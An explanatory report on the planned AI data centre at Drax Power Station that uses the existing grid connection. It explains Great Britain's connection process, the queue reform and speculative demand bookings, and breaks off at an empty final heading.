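# The Drax data centre and its use of the power station's existing grid connection

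## The Drax plan and the electricity terms needed to follow it

Drax Power Station, near Selby in North Yorkshire, is the largest power station in Britain. It burned coal for most of its life and now burns wood pellets. On 3 November 2026 its owner, Drax Group, together with the investment firm Brookfield, Brookfield's computing company Radiant and the Qatari company Qai, announced plans for an artificial intelligence (AI) data centre on the station's land. A data centre is a building full of computers, and a large one for AI can use as much electricity as a city. In Great Britain it may take years before the electricity network can supply a new one. The partners hope to open a first phase of up to 100 megawatts (MW) in the first quarter of 2028, drawing power from the public grid through the station's existing equipment.

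### Who would do what

Drax announced in a stock-exchange notice that it had signed an agreement to develop a partnership with Brookfield and Radiant. Qai takes part through a joint venture with Brookfield. Nobody has committed to build yet, because each party still has to take a final investment decision.

Drax would lead on land, planning and power integration, which means wiring the data centre into the site and the network, and would manage power imports from the grid. Radiant would lead on design and on finding customers. It wants commitments from an anchor tenant, the first large customer for the computing capacity, before construction starts. The Brookfield-Qai venture would bring the capital and some operating expertise. In the first phase, Drax would provide the land and the grid connection, but its generators would not supply the data centre directly. When Drax first set out the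 idea in December 2025, its chief executive, Will Gardiner, described the company's share more broadly, as "the land and the power connection and the power", in an interview for Reuters' *Drax Plans to Turn Coal-Era Power Station Into Data Centre by 2027* (2025).

Brookfield manages more than $1 trillion for pension funds, insurers and other investors. Brookfield (2025) announced the $20bn venture with Qai for projects in Qatar and selected other countries, and described Qai as a subsidiary of the Qatar Investment Authority, the state's sovereign wealth fund. Brookfield now mentions £20bn for Drax, which Stan (2026), in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain's largest power station*, converts to $26.8bn. The full development would therefore cost more than the whole venture as announced, and would presumably need other funding too.

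Radiant is the youngest of the four. Brookfield created it to offer AI chips on demand, and in February 2026 it merged with Ori Industries, a London firm that makes software for running AI computing. Reuters' *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion after merger* (2026) put the merged company's value at $1.3bn, citing three people with knowledge of the deal and a document. Ori's founder, Mahdi Yahya, is now Radiant's chief executive. The chipmaker Nvidia invested in the Brookfield fund behind Radiant and will supply Radiant's chips. Tech.eu's *Radiant and Ori merge to deliver sovereign AI cloud at utility scale* (2026) reported that Radiant also plans to follow Nvidia's DSX reference design, a standard plan for AI data centres, and to sell computing on long contracts to governments, telecoms operators and selected large companies.

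### The phases and the money

| Phase | Size | Dates | Where the power would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 MW | Open from the first quarter of 2028 | The public grid, through existing equipment |
| 2 | 500 MW (see below) | 2028 to 2031 | The station's own generators |
| 3 | No figure yet | After 2031 | The station's own generators |

The three phases together would exceed 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. Drax calls Phase 1 a target and the other two phases ambitions, which is a fair distinction since only Phase 1 has a planning application in preparation.

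Drax described Phase 2 in two ways on the same day. In the stock-exchange notice, it wrote of "an additional 500MW", which would bring the site to 600 MW by 2031. In the press release, it wrote of an ambition to "ramp up to 500MW", which could mean 500 MW for the whole site, and so only 400 MW of new capacity. The 600 MW total seems more likely, because later in the notice Drax links the 500 MW to supply from its own generators, whereas Phase 1 would run on grid power. Stan also took the figure to mean another 500 MW.

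Either way, much of the project would come after 2030, the government's target year. *Enabling the UK's digital future*, Drax's project page, presents the plans alongside a national aim of 6 GW of data centres by that year. Even if Phase 2 ran on schedule and reached its full size by then, the site would supply about a tenth of the 6 GW. Phase 1 alone would supply less than 2%, although Drax expects it to rank among the largest data centres now in the country.

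Brookfield estimates that Phase 1 would take an initial £2.5bn and that the whole development could exceed £20bn. The larger figure includes the chips, so it is not directly comparable with figures from developers who quote only the cost of the buildings. Brookfield's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025) divides a projected $7 trillion of worldwide AI infrastructure spending into $4 trillion for computing hardware, $2 trillion for data centres, $0.5 trillion for power and transmission and $0.5 trillion for everything else. On the same split, a little over £11bn of the £20bn at Drax would go on hardware and about £1.4bn on power. This is only a rough guide, because Brookfield counts chip design and manufacturing under hardware and because Drax already has much of its electrical equipment. Power is still a small part of the total cost, but the developer cannot earn anything from the rest of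 the investment without it.

### The site

The estate covers more than 1,000 acres beside one of the country's largest substations. A substation is a fenced yard of switches and transformers where power lines meet and electricity changes voltage. Drax also lists cooling systems and nearby fibre-optic cables among the site's attractions. A data centre needs cooling because its computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

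Everything Drax publishes about the site cites about 4 GW of "grid access" and 2.6 GW of working generation. The station once had six coal-fired units of roughly 660 MW each, which together could send out almost 4 GW. Drax closed two of them and converted the other four to burn biomass, in this case compressed wood pellets. Those four make up the 2.6 GW. Drax describes them as dispatchable, meaning that operators can turn their output up or down when the system needs it, which they cannot do with wind or sunshine. Drax also describes their power as low-carbon, though Stan notes that analysts call the station Britain's biggest emitter of carbon dioxide.

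Majid, in *Drax to open first data centre and scale back pellet production*, reported that the data centre would import power through infrastructure that originally supported coal generation. Whether the 1.4 GW difference between 4 GW and 2.6 GW is unused connection capacity available to a data centre depends on what "grid access" means. Explaining that requires some electricity terms.

### Power and energy

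Power is the rate at which electricity flows, measured in watts. A British kettle uses about 3,000 watts, so 100 megawatts (MW), or 100 million watts, would run about 33,000 kettles at once. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data centre that draws 100 MW for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), and one that does so all year uses 876,000 MWh.

Customers pay mostly for energy, but network companies size a connection by power, because the wires and transformers must carry the highest flow, however briefly it lasts. Great Britain's peak demand in 2025/26 was 45 GW. The 100 MW first phase would be about 0.2% of that, and the full 1 GW a little over 2%. The first phase is a small addition to the national system but a large one for any single place, particularly as AI computers tend to run day and night, while a town's demand falls overnight.

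### Transmission and distribution

Electricity travels long distances over the transmission network, the lines on tall pylons that in England and Wales run at 275,000 or 400,000 volts. Sending it at high voltage wastes less energy. Transformers then lower the voltage for the distribution networks, which serve streets, offices and most factories. Big power stations such as Drax feed the transmission network directly. A data centre may connect to either network, depending mainly on its size and what is nearby.

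A new connection depends on local equipment (a cable, a transformer and a place at a substation) and on the wider network behind it, which may lack room for the extra flow. Reinforcement means the new lines, transformers and substations that make room, and it can take far longer to build than the data centre itself. Energisation is the moment when a finished connection goes live.

### Export and import capacity

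A power station holds a contract that allows it to put up to a certain amount of power onto the transmission network. This amount is its export capacity, which the industry calls Transmission Entry Capacity. Import capacity is the amount of power it is allowed to draw from the network. Power stations need some import capacity to run pumps and fans and to start up when their generators are cold, but much less than they need for export.

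The same transformer can carry power in either direction, but import and export rights are separate because the two directions put different demands on the network. When Drax is generating, the surrounding lines carry its output to customers elsewhere, and a data centre next door would reduce the load on them by using some of that power. When Drax is not generating, those lines have to bring in power for the data centre from other stations, perhaps on a cold evening when demand is already high. Network engineers must check that the lines can do this before they agree to a large new import, because a long record of exporting does not show that they can.

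The 4 GW figure matches the output of the old six-unit coal station, which suggests that it refers to export capacity. Drax does not say how much of it, if any, covers import. A site could have 1.4 GW of unused export capacity and still lack the right to draw 100 MW from the grid.

### In front of the meter and behind it

A customer who takes electricity from the public grid is in front of the meter, even if there is a power station next door. A customer who gets electricity from a generator on the same site, without using the public grid, is behind the meter. Phase 1 at Drax would be in front of the meter. The later phases would be behind it, and the station's biomass units would supply the data centre under a long-term contract.

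The publicity blurs the difference between the phases. Gardiner said in the announcement that Drax is one of few British sites able to supply reliable power "directly to data centre customers" from existing generation. That applies to the later phases. In Phase 1, the data centre would contractually be another grid customer, and the grid would have to supply it whether or not Drax was running.

### Who decides

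Three organisations matter most for a connection at Drax. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) is a public body that runs the electricity system, keeping supply equal to demand from minute to minute, and manages applications to connect to the transmission network. The transmission owner owns the high-voltage lines and substations in an area and builds new ones. At Drax this is National Grid Electricity Transmission, a private company that is separate from NESO despite the similar name. Ofgem, the energy regulator, approves the rules both follow when handling connections and limits what the network companies may charge.

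A developer contracts with NESO and depends on the transmission owner for the engineering. Neither NESO nor the transmission owner can change the rules without Ofgem. Drax said in its press release that Phase 1 is conditional on approvals from the government and "the system operator", which is NESO.

### What 100 MW would run

Radiant has not said which chips it would install at Drax, so any count rests on assumptions. This estimate assumes Nvidia racks, cabinets that each hold 72 AI chips and draw about 130 kilowatts (kW), roughly the figure for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It also assumes that cooling and electrical losses add 20% to what the computers use. If the whole site draws 100 MW, the computers get about 83 MW, enough for about 640 racks, or 46,000 chips. The £2.5bn for Phase 1 would then come to about £54,000 per chip, including the building and everything else.

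The estimate also depends heavily on other assumptions. Newer racks do more computing but draw more power, and at 200 kW a rack the site would hold about 30,000 chips. It is also unclear whether the 100 MW includes cooling and losses. In one passage of its notice Drax writes of "up to 100MW of compute capacity", and developers often use such phrases for the computers alone. If Drax does too, the site could hold about 55,000 Blackwell chips, but with cooling and losses it would draw 120 MW from the grid, and the import contract would have to cover that amount.

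### The question of speed

Bioenergy News' *Drax outlines plan to convert coal-era facilities into data centre by 2027* reports that British data-centre operators often wait years for power. Richard Gwilliam, who directs planning for the station's future, made this the centre of the company's case in an essay for Drax earlier in 2026. He listed long lead times, constraints on both transmission and distribution, and rising connection costs, and argued that reusing the station's equipment would avoid a decade's wait for network reinforcement. Gwilliam has an interest in promoting the site, and his argument does not separate having the equipment from being able to draw the power. Drax clearly has transformers, land and a very large substation next door, but the network behind the substation may not be able to deliver another 100 MW to the site, and Drax may not already hold the right to take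 it.

The questions are how a site built to supply power to the grid could start drawing power from it sooner than a new site could, and whether that would really mean bypassing the queue.

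## How a new data centre gets a grid connection in Great Britain

Most developers do not have a power station's old equipment to reuse. A company that wants to build a 100 MW data centre in a field has to apply for a connection, show that it controls the land, wait while engineers study the network, sign an offer, provide financial guarantees and meet a series of deadlines. It can switch on only once its own link to the network is finished, along with any reinforcement behind that link. The paperwork takes about a year once applications are open, but reinforcement can take a decade.

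### Which network to join

A 100 MW project could connect to the transmission network, or to a distribution network if a nearby substation has plenty of spare capacity. The developer applies to the National Energy System Operator (NESO) for a transmission connection, or to the distribution network operator, which owns the local lines, for a distribution connection.

A data centre that connects to the distribution network usually still depends on the transmission network, which supplies much of the power in the local lines. If the new load might overload transmission equipment upstream, the local operator has to ask NESO to study the effect, in what is called a Transmission Entry Assessment. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on data-centre connections, explains that no common threshold triggers an assessment. The need for one depends mainly on whether the distribution network has spare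 capacity at that location. If the assessment shows that the transmission network lacks capacity, the data centre has to wait for transmission works, even if its local cable and transformer are ready.

Large projects normally need an assessment. Ofgem looked at 14.1 GW of data centres seeking distribution connections and found only five projects above 40 MW that did not need one. Those five had connection dates in 2027 or 2028, which suggests that the wait can be short where the network has spare capacity.

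### First come, first served

Until the reform of 2025, a project's place in the queue depended on the date it accepted its connection offer, as Ofgem's *Summary Decision Document* (2025) sets out. Engineers studying a new application had to allow for the projects ahead of it. Suppose a substation had room for another 100 MW, and a developer with no money had already signed for that capacity. The next applicant would have to wait for a new transformer, although the first developer might never build anything.

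The network companies knew that many projects would drop out and made assumptions about which ones. Ofgem concluded that the queue had become too large and too uncertain to manage this way. New applications, most of them from generators and batteries, rose from 233 GW in the 2019/20 financial year to 444 GW in 2023/24. By April 2025, projects totalling 213 GW held offers to connect before the end of 2030. The networks had connected about 8 GW a year over the previous six years, and at that rate connecting the 213 GW would take more than 26 years.

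### The two gates

In April 2025 Ofgem approved a new process designed by NESO, called Target Model Option 4+ (TMO4+). It orders the queue by whether projects are ready to proceed and whether the energy system needs them. NESO applied these tests to projects already in the queue as well as new ones, because the queue was growing so fast that testing only new projects would not have helped in time.

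Projects that fail the tests get a Gate 1 offer, which is little more than an acknowledgement. According to NESO's *Queue Formation FAQs* (2025), existing customers who get a Gate 1 offer lose their connection date and their place in the queue. Developers can try again in a later application round. Projects that pass get a Gate 2 offer, with a confirmed date and connection point.

To show that a project is ready, a developer mostly has to show that it has rights to the land. *Connecting data centres to the electricity networks*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the accepted evidence: a freehold, a lease of at least 20 years, or an option to acquire either. Developers who rely on compulsory purchase need planning consent instead. The site must also be large enough for the power requested, which NESO checks against a table of megawatts per hectare.

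The land rights test is fairly easy to pass, a concern Ofgem recorded when it approved the requirement. The developer of the 100 MW site could pass with an option on the field, before it had a customer, finance or permission to build. NESO had considered asking for a planning application or planning consent. One objection was that developers often need details of the grid connection, such as the cable route, before they can apply for planning permission. Another was that they would have to spend heavily on an application without knowing whether they could ever connect. Hogan Lovells point out that the land rights test may still be awkward for data centres, which often acquire land later in their development than generators do.

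The second test, strategic need, in practice restricts only generation and storage projects. They must fit the government's Clean Power 2030 Action Plan, which sets how much of each technology the system needs in each region by 2030 and 2035. A solar developer that owns its land can still miss out on a Gate 2 offer because its region already has enough solar. According to the UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), more than 300 GW of surplus generation and storage was moved down the queue.

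Ofgem treats every demand project as needed, so no regional cap applies to data centres. *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), a review by the law firm CMS, describes readiness as the only test a demand project has to pass for a Gate 2 offer. The reform could free capacity for data centres by removing other kinds of project, but it included no way to choose between data centres except by checking their land. The government consulted in March 2026 on whether to add a strategic test for data centres.

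### From application to offer

The developer of the 100 MW site begins with a pre-application meeting with NESO, then submits details including the project's size and type. Under the old process, it could apply at any time. NESO now plans to take transmission applications in rounds, probably two a year, so a developer that just missed one would wait about six months for the next.

The change of system has itself lengthened the wait. The transmission queue closed to new applications at the end of June 2025 while NESO and the network companies worked through the existing projects. In December 2025, NESO expected the next round no earlier than the second quarter of 2026. In July 2026, HSF Kramer's *UK grid connections reform* (2026) still described the next round as upcoming. A developer who found a site in the summer of 2025 could have waited a year without being able to apply for a transmission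 connection.

Applying for a grid connection costs little. For 2026/27, NESO charges £40,300 plus VAT for a new demand connection of up to 100 MW in most of England and Wales, and up to £62,800 in parts of Scotland. The £40,300 fee rises to £50,250 for a connection just over 100 MW. If the project applies to a distribution network instead, NESO charges £4,050 for an initial check of the transmission side and £23,250 for a full assessment. The local operator also charges for its own work. Under National Grid's *Connection Offer Expenses Guidance* (2026), which covers its distribution business, developers of high-voltage schemes must pay assessment and design fees even if they turn the offer down.

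Engineers, mostly at the transmission owner, then model the flows on the network with the new load added, including at times of high demand and with important equipment out of service, and list the works needed to keep the network within its limits. The transmission owner passes its proposals to NESO, which turns them into an offer to the developer. NESO's *Connections Offer Process*, written for the old system, allowed three months from a valid application to an offer. In the new rounds, NESO and the transmission owners design the network for a batch of projects together, which should produce better plans but may take longer than studying one project.

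The developer has three months to sign the offer. It can instead let the offer lapse, or reject it and move to Gate 1. The wait for a round is up to six months, the studies take three and signing takes up to three, so the process can take about a year. That is a small part of the delays data-centre companies complain about, and most of the rest comes after signing.

### Guarantees and deadlines

Once a developer signs an offer, the network companies must start spending money on the project. If the developer then withdrew, other electricity customers could have to pay for works that nobody needed. The developer therefore has to provide securities, which are guarantees in the form of cash, a letter of credit or a bond. For a demand project, the securities must cover the full cost of the transmission works it requires, while a generator's securities cover only a share, which falls as its project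 advances.

Securities can be very large for a data centre that needs substantial reinforcement. Ofgem calculated them for 19 data centres and found that they ranged from 0.9% to 46% of the estimated project cost, with a median of 7.9%. It assumed an average construction cost of £9.5m per MW, so a 100 MW data centre would cost £950m and its securities could be anything from about £9m to £437m, or about £75m at the median. Nineteen projects are too few to establish what is typical of the whole queue, but the spread shows how much the securities depend on location. A developer may have little to guarantee where the nearby network is strong, but may be unable to raise the guarantee at all where it is weak, even if the data centre is a sound business.

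A pending change to industry rules would treat demand more like generation. In the same sample, it would cut the average security around the time of signing to 0.2% of project cost, or about £2m for the 100 MW site. Ofgem had not decided whether to approve the change when it published those figures in July 2026.

The developer must also meet milestones set by counting back from its connection date. Since November 2023 NESO has been able to end the agreement of a transmission customer who misses them. The deadlines are looser for projects with distant dates:

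| What the developer must have done | Latest time before connection, for a project due in 2–3 years | Latest time before connection, for a project due in 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Started the planning process | 18 months | 48 months |
| Secured planning permission | 12 months | 30 months |
| Submitted designs for any connection works it will build itself | 12 months | 21 months |
| Agreed a construction plan | 9 months | 18 months |
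| Committed to the project | 6 months | 15 months |
| Started construction | 3 months | 15 months |

These deadlines are backstops and a poor guide to how long the work takes, since nobody could build a 100 MW data centre in three months. They can also let a stalled project stay in the queue for a long time. With a connection date at the start of 2037, the developer of the field would not have to begin the planning process until the start of 2033, and could keep its place until then by maintaining its land rights and securities.

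### Building the connection

The first set of works is the site's own link to the grid, which needs a cable, transformers and switchgear (the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits and cuts the power during a fault). Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) explains that network companies have traditionally offered large users only a lower-voltage connection, assuming that the transmission owner would install the transformers to step the power down. The developer then has to wait for the transmission owner to buy and fit them. In Scotland, demand customers can already get a high-voltage connection and step the power down in their own substation. NESO and National Grid Electricity Transmission are working on the same option for England and Wales.

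According to CMS, a developer may build the last stretch of its transmission connection, up to two kilometres, and then hand it over to the transmission owner. This helps if the owner's construction teams are busy and the site is close to a suitable substation. If the site is further away, the developer depends on the transmission owner to build the rest.

Customers pay for the connection equipment through an annual charge. In an example from NESO, the charge for £3m of equipment is £233,400 in the first year, about 8% of the equipment's value, and falls each year as the equipment depreciates. The example assumes the transmission owner earns a 4% return. At the 5.02% that National Grid Electricity Transmission can earn in 2026/27 under the standard method, the first-year charge would be about £264,000. This is a minor expense for a data centre costing hundreds of millions of pounds.

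The second set of works, reinforcement, may be far from the site, for example on a line two counties away that many projects need. The transmission owner has to design it, obtain planning permission and access to land, order the equipment and find times when it can switch off existing lines to work on them safely. The developer has no control over this work, so it may finish its buildings and cable but have no right to draw the full 100 MW until the reinforcement is complete.

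Energisation is the last step, after engineers have tested the new equipment, and it is short compared with the works before it. The date in the contract can change because NESO and the distribution companies have contractual powers to move it, and CMS found that developers generally have very limited recourse if a connection is late. At one London project by the data-centre company Pure DC, about a third of the power on offer was delayed by more than a decade, according to its president, Dawn Childs, in the Cyprus Mail's *AI gold rush transforms dormant British industrial sites into powered land* (2026), a Reuters report. The company had to find another way to make the site profitable.

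### Three causes of delay

The UK Government attributes delays in new connections to slow or stalled projects in the queue, the time it takes to build networks, and supply chain constraints. These problems need different remedies, although developers often call all three "the queue".

The shortage of grid capacity is partly a result of queue order. A substation may have 100 MW to spare, but other developers already hold contracts for it. If NESO removes developers who will never build, or moves them behind projects that are ready, another project can use the capacity without waiting for new equipment. TMO4+ addresses this problem.

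Moving up the queue does not overcome a physical lack of capacity. If the lines into an area can carry only another 50 MW on a winter evening, a 100 MW data centre at the front of the queue may get that 50 MW, but it will have to wait for construction to get the rest. The government attributes the long build times to decades of underinvestment in the networks, and counts 80 transmission projects as critical to its 2030 clean-power target alone.

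Equipment and skilled staff are also in short supply. Industry representatives told Ofgem that developers often have to order transformers and switchgear well before construction because of manufacturing and delivery times. Ofgem therefore proposes to ask for proof of an order between 12 and 30 months before connection, which gives a rough idea of the lead times. Network planners spend part of their limited time on projects that they know will probably never connect, and the government says that the supply of skills is one of the things it must improve to build networks faster.

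Reordering the queue solves only the first of these problems. It eases the other two slightly, because network companies can drop reinforcement planned only for projects that have lost their places. Ofgem estimated that the reform would avoid tens of billions of pounds of such works, which also saves equipment and planners' time. But viable projects must still wait for any new lines or transformers they need. The UK Government accepts that the benefits of TMO4+ depend heavily on location and that some demand projects will not connect any sooner. In June 2026 Ofgem still described the time needed to build networks and generation as "a key source of delay" for well-advanced demand projects.

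Nscale, a British AI company, is building a data centre at Loughton in Essex that is close in size to the 100 MW example. The project has planning permission, a 90 MW connection agreement and Microsoft as its main customer. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*, drawing on a report by Sifted, states that Nscale then learned the power would not arrive in time for the planned opening in 2027. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) gives the same account. Neither article explains which works are late. Loughton would rank near the top by any test of readiness, so a better-ordered queue alone would probably not have let it open on time.

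### How long projects wait

Published estimates of the wait for a connection vary by a factor of about two. The longest, 12 to 15 years, is from a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail in April 2026, which attributed the waits to the number of applications and the need to upgrade transmission lines. *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*, published by the technology trade body techUK in February 2026, gave up to eight years. *The New Race for Power*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gave seven or eight years in June, and The Next Web later reported that some projects faced close to a decade. *The energy nexus*, by the law firm BCLP, mentions viable projects with offered connection dates in 2037 and beyond. The most distant dates are in Ofgem's decision of April 2025, which found new offers reaching into the 2040s, but those included offers to generators as well as to sites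 that use electricity.

None of these figures is an average. "Up to eight years" describes the worst cases techUK had in mind, and the Reuters figure appears in an article based on more than 20 interviews, not on a count of projects. Trade bodies and law firms hear most from companies in difficulty, and some of them sell advice on resolving it. The figures also mix dates offered before and after the reform. Many of the older dates were based on the assumption that projects since moved to Gate 1 would connect first, so the date in a reformed offer could be considerably earlier. An offered date is only a forecast, though, and can slip, as Pure DC and Nscale both found.

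More recent evidence confirms the problem but measures it only indirectly. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing from late November, wrote that limited capacity means it can take years to get permission to connect. The research firm DC Byte told Reuters that of 61 British data-centre projects it had tracked since late 2022, only 7% were complete or under construction, against 46% in Germany and 40% in France. Slow connections are probably part of the reason, but so are Britain's high electricity prices, which contributed to OpenAI's decision in April 2026 to pause a large project in north-east England.

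A wait for a grid connection delays a project only if it is longer than the time needed to complete the building. Equinix, an American data-centre operator, bought a site north of London that already had outline planning permission and a confirmed grid connection. It hopes to start construction in early 2027 and have a working data centre in 2031. A four-year wait for a connection would not delay a project on that schedule, but an eight-year wait would leave an expensive building idle or, more likely, prevent it from being built.

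The connection date for a 100 MW data centre on a new site depends more on its location than on anything the developer does after buying the land. Near a substation with spare capacity, it might connect within two or three years of signing, as the developers of the five distribution projects in Ofgem's sample hope to. If the grid needs major reinforcement first, a wait of seven years or more is realistic, and even a perfect application would do little to shorten it.

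## Why the queue grew and how it holds back AI data centres

Projects waiting to draw power from the British network held contracts for 41 GW in November 2024 and 125 GW by June 2025, nearly three times the country's peak demand. Almost all the growth was on the transmission network, where contracted demand rose from 17 GW to 97 GW, while the distribution networks added about 5 GW. Ofgem, which published these figures in July 2026, attributes about 73 GW of the total to some 315 data centres. Most of the rest is for hydrogen plants, industrial sites and transport projects.

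### What is in the demand queue

The data centres range from 1 MW to 1,500 MW, and the big ones hold nearly all the capacity:

| Size of data centre | Projects | Total capacity (MW) | Share of data-centre capacity | Average project (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 10–50 MW | 47 | 1,370 | 1.9% | 29 |
| 50–100 MW | 51 | 3,492 | 4.8% | 68 |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36,632 | 50.2% | 221 |
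| 500 MW and over | 40 | 31,408 | 43.0% | 785 |

Projects of 100 MW or more make up 93% of the capacity in the queue. The average project is about 230 MW, so the first phase at Drax would be small for the queue, while the full development of more than 1 GW would be among the largest. Because so few developers hold so much of the capacity, the national total can change by more than 1 GW when one of them signs or gives up.

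Ofgem compiled its count from several sources. NESO ran a voluntary survey in November 2025, then sent a mandatory request for information to demand projects in the transmission queue in March 2026. The distribution companies surveyed their customers that same month, but replies were voluntary, so the transmission figures are probably more reliable than the distribution ones. Ofgem also checked the replies against the public register of companies. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, an issue of a newsletter for building contractors, points out that Ofgem dates the 125 GW to June 2025 but gives no date for the 73 GW. The claim that data centres are "58% of the queue" is therefore approximate.

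On 7 December 2026, Ofgem published a newer count of 373 projects totalling 75.8 GW. Campbell (2026) reported it in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the technology companies' expansion. The 150% in the title is based on a government figure of 51.5 GW for peak demand across the United Kingdom. The requests equal 168% of the 45 GW that Ofgem uses for peak demand in Great Britain. Since the July count, the number of projects has risen by 18% and their total capacity by only 4%, perhaps because smaller projects have joined or Ofgem has become better at finding them.

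### The other queue

Data centres wait in the demand queue, but news reports about "the grid queue" often refer to a separate queue of power stations, wind and solar farms and batteries that want to put power onto the network. That queue exceeded 700 GW in December 2025, which NESO put at about four times what the country needs by 2030. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) describes how NESO then cut it to 283 GW under the new rules. Headlines that the queue has more than halved refer to this cut.

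The demand queue went through the same exercise but hardly shrank. NESO put 98.5 GW of large electricity users in line for firm offers, roughly as much demand as the transmission network had under contract in June 2025. National Grid (2026), whose transmission business owns the lines at Drax, reported in February that its part of the revised queue included about 70 GW of directly connected demand.

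The results differed because the cap on generation and storage did not apply to demand. Both groups had to pass the readiness test, but only 4.5 GW of the 554.8 GW of generation and storage left without a fixed date formally failed it. The test may have deterred more than it rejected, because developers chose to go without a date for another 205.7 GW and never applied for 127.3 GW, and some of those projects would presumably have failed. Ofgem (2025) acknowledged in November that the lack of a test of need had unintentionally let the demand queue outgrow "even the most ambitious demand forecasts".

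The rules explain at most part of the surge, because Ofgem approved them only in April 2025, when much of it may already have happened. But developers could see the change coming, and some of the rise may have been a rush to apply before the transmission queue closed that June.

### Why developers ask for more than they will build

Land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. A signed connection offer gives the developer the right to build a data centre there, but no obligation to do so. At £40,300 an application, a developer could apply for connections at ten 100 MW sites for about £400,000, or 0.04% of what Ofgem estimates it would cost to build one 100 MW data centre. If the developer sells one site, the profit can easily cover the cost of the unsuccessful applications.

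Ofgem calls a place in the queue inexpensive to obtain and keep, but developers must provide securities after signing. The median security in Ofgem's sample, about £75m for a 100 MW site, is above the top of the range Ofgem now proposes for an extra fee to deter speculators, and no developer would guarantee that much for a project it wasn't serious about. Ofgem's description fits best where the site needs little reinforcement and the guarantee is small, or where the developer has applied but not yet signed.

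Many of the developers never intended to run a data centre. Ofgem identifies five broad types:

- Hyperscalers, the largest technology companies, need computing for their own services and may build for themselves or rent.
- Co-location providers run data centres and lease the space or computing to others.
- Energy and infrastructure companies look for a partner to develop a site they control. Drax fits this description.
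- Powered land developers assemble land, planning permission and a grid connection, then sell the package.
- Independent landowners try to do the same with land they already have.

Only the hyperscalers and the customers of co-location providers use the computing, and there are far fewer of them than there are people offering sites. Suppose one cloud company wants 500 MW somewhere in Britain, and four developers hope to win the contract. Each applies for 500 MW at five sites, because any site could fail on planning, land or grid. The queue then contains 10 GW of applications for a single 500 MW building, even though every developer has behaved sensibly and none has lied to NESO.

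IET's *Data centres face hefty fees to secure connections* attributes speculative booking to the long waits under the old first-come, first-served rule. A long queue gives applicants a reason to apply early and in several places, which makes the queue longer.

### Batteries that became data centres

Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers of at least 9 GW of projects already in the transmission queue changed their connection requests from batteries to data centres. Both need flat land near a substation, and a developer whose battery is not needed has a strong reason to find another use for the land.

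The queue held far more battery capacity than the 23 to 27 GW that the government's plan calls for by 2030. NESO gave places to 83.2 GW and turned away another 152.9 GW that had passed the readiness test. The developers it turned away still have the land rights that a data centre needs to qualify, and they face no cap if they reapply as data centres. *How the Demand Connections’ reform will impact data centre development*, by Foot Anstey, a law firm that advises such developers, cites the crowded battery queue as one reason for their growing interest in data centres. Several companies and trade bodies have told Ofgem to expect more switching when applications reopen.

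Ofgem does not explain how it arrived at the 9 GW figure, which is hard to check. In March 2026 NESO refused an environmental information request for the number of such changes, in *FOI/25/294 Modification applications and data centres* (2026). It said that it does not record them centrally and that staff would have to read more than 300 applications from over 200 projects to count them. If 9 GW is about right, switching accounts for roughly an eighth of the data-centre queue, so most of the growth must have other causes.

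### How much of it is real

Ofgem calls a project speculative if it has no credible customer or no developer who seems able and willing to finish it, and non-viable if it is unlikely to connect for another reason, such as failing to get planning permission. It believes the queue contains a "material volume" of both but has not quantified either.

Building all 73 GW would cost £693bn at £9.5m per MW, or about 23% of the UK's annual output. Ofgem cites Bloomberg's estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend a combined $650bn or so on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. Britain would have to attract more than a year of those companies' global spending. This might be possible over a decade, but it is very unlikely.

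NESO itself expects connected data-centre capacity to grow only from 2 GW in 2025 to 8.7 GW in 2036, an increase equal to about 9% of the 73 GW. The other 91% cannot all be speculative, because some projects have later connection dates and others may be good projects that the network cannot serve in time. Still, NESO says the pipeline is likely to "significantly overstate" peak demand from data centres, and The Stack's *300+ data centres jostle for new UK grid connections* quotes one person in the business as saying "Nobody in this industry believes all of that is real."

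Data centres that do get built may also draw much less power than they reserve. According to government statistics that GridteamAI cites, British data centres took 4.5 million MWh from the grid in 2024. That is an average of about 0.5 GW, or a quarter of their connected capacity. Operators presumably keep some of the difference for growth and their busiest hours. AI sites may use more of their capacity, because their chips are too expensive to leave idle.

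### What speculative places do to real projects

Speculative projects delay real ones partly by holding capacity that others could use and partly by distorting plans for new capacity. In the example above, five of the twenty sites that make up the 10 GW might be in one region. Engineers there would have to plan for 2.5 GW of new demand and might conclude that the region needs a new transmission line. A smaller developer nearby, with a customer and planning permission, would then get a connection date that depends on the new line, even though the existing line could supply all the projects that will actually be built.

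If the network company builds for every contract, electricity customers may have to cover the cost of unused lines, minus whatever the company can recover from the securities. If it assumes that most projects will drop out, it has to guess which ones, and a wrong guess delays a real project. Mistakes become more expensive as individual data centres grow, because a 500 MW project is much more likely than a 20 MW one to require major works.

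A distant connection date can also make a good project unviable. Lenders and customers are reluctant to commit to a building that cannot open until the late 2030s. Without them, the developer cannot show progress, and its project begins to look like the speculative ones in the queue.

Nobody has measured how much of the delay comes from speculation and how much from a real shortage of lines and substations. In September 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that the government, Ofgem and NESO were not yet tracking whether connections were getting faster. It also found that 50 of 56 grid upgrades needed for the 2030 clean-power plan were due to finish later than their optimal date. Mark Pestridge, who runs the data-centre operator Telehouse Europe, supports charging applicants a refundable fee, but he is quoted in ITPro's *Ofgem mulls fees for data center grid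 connection requests* as saying that reforming the queue "will not resolve the underlying capacity challenge".

### Six gigawatts by 2030

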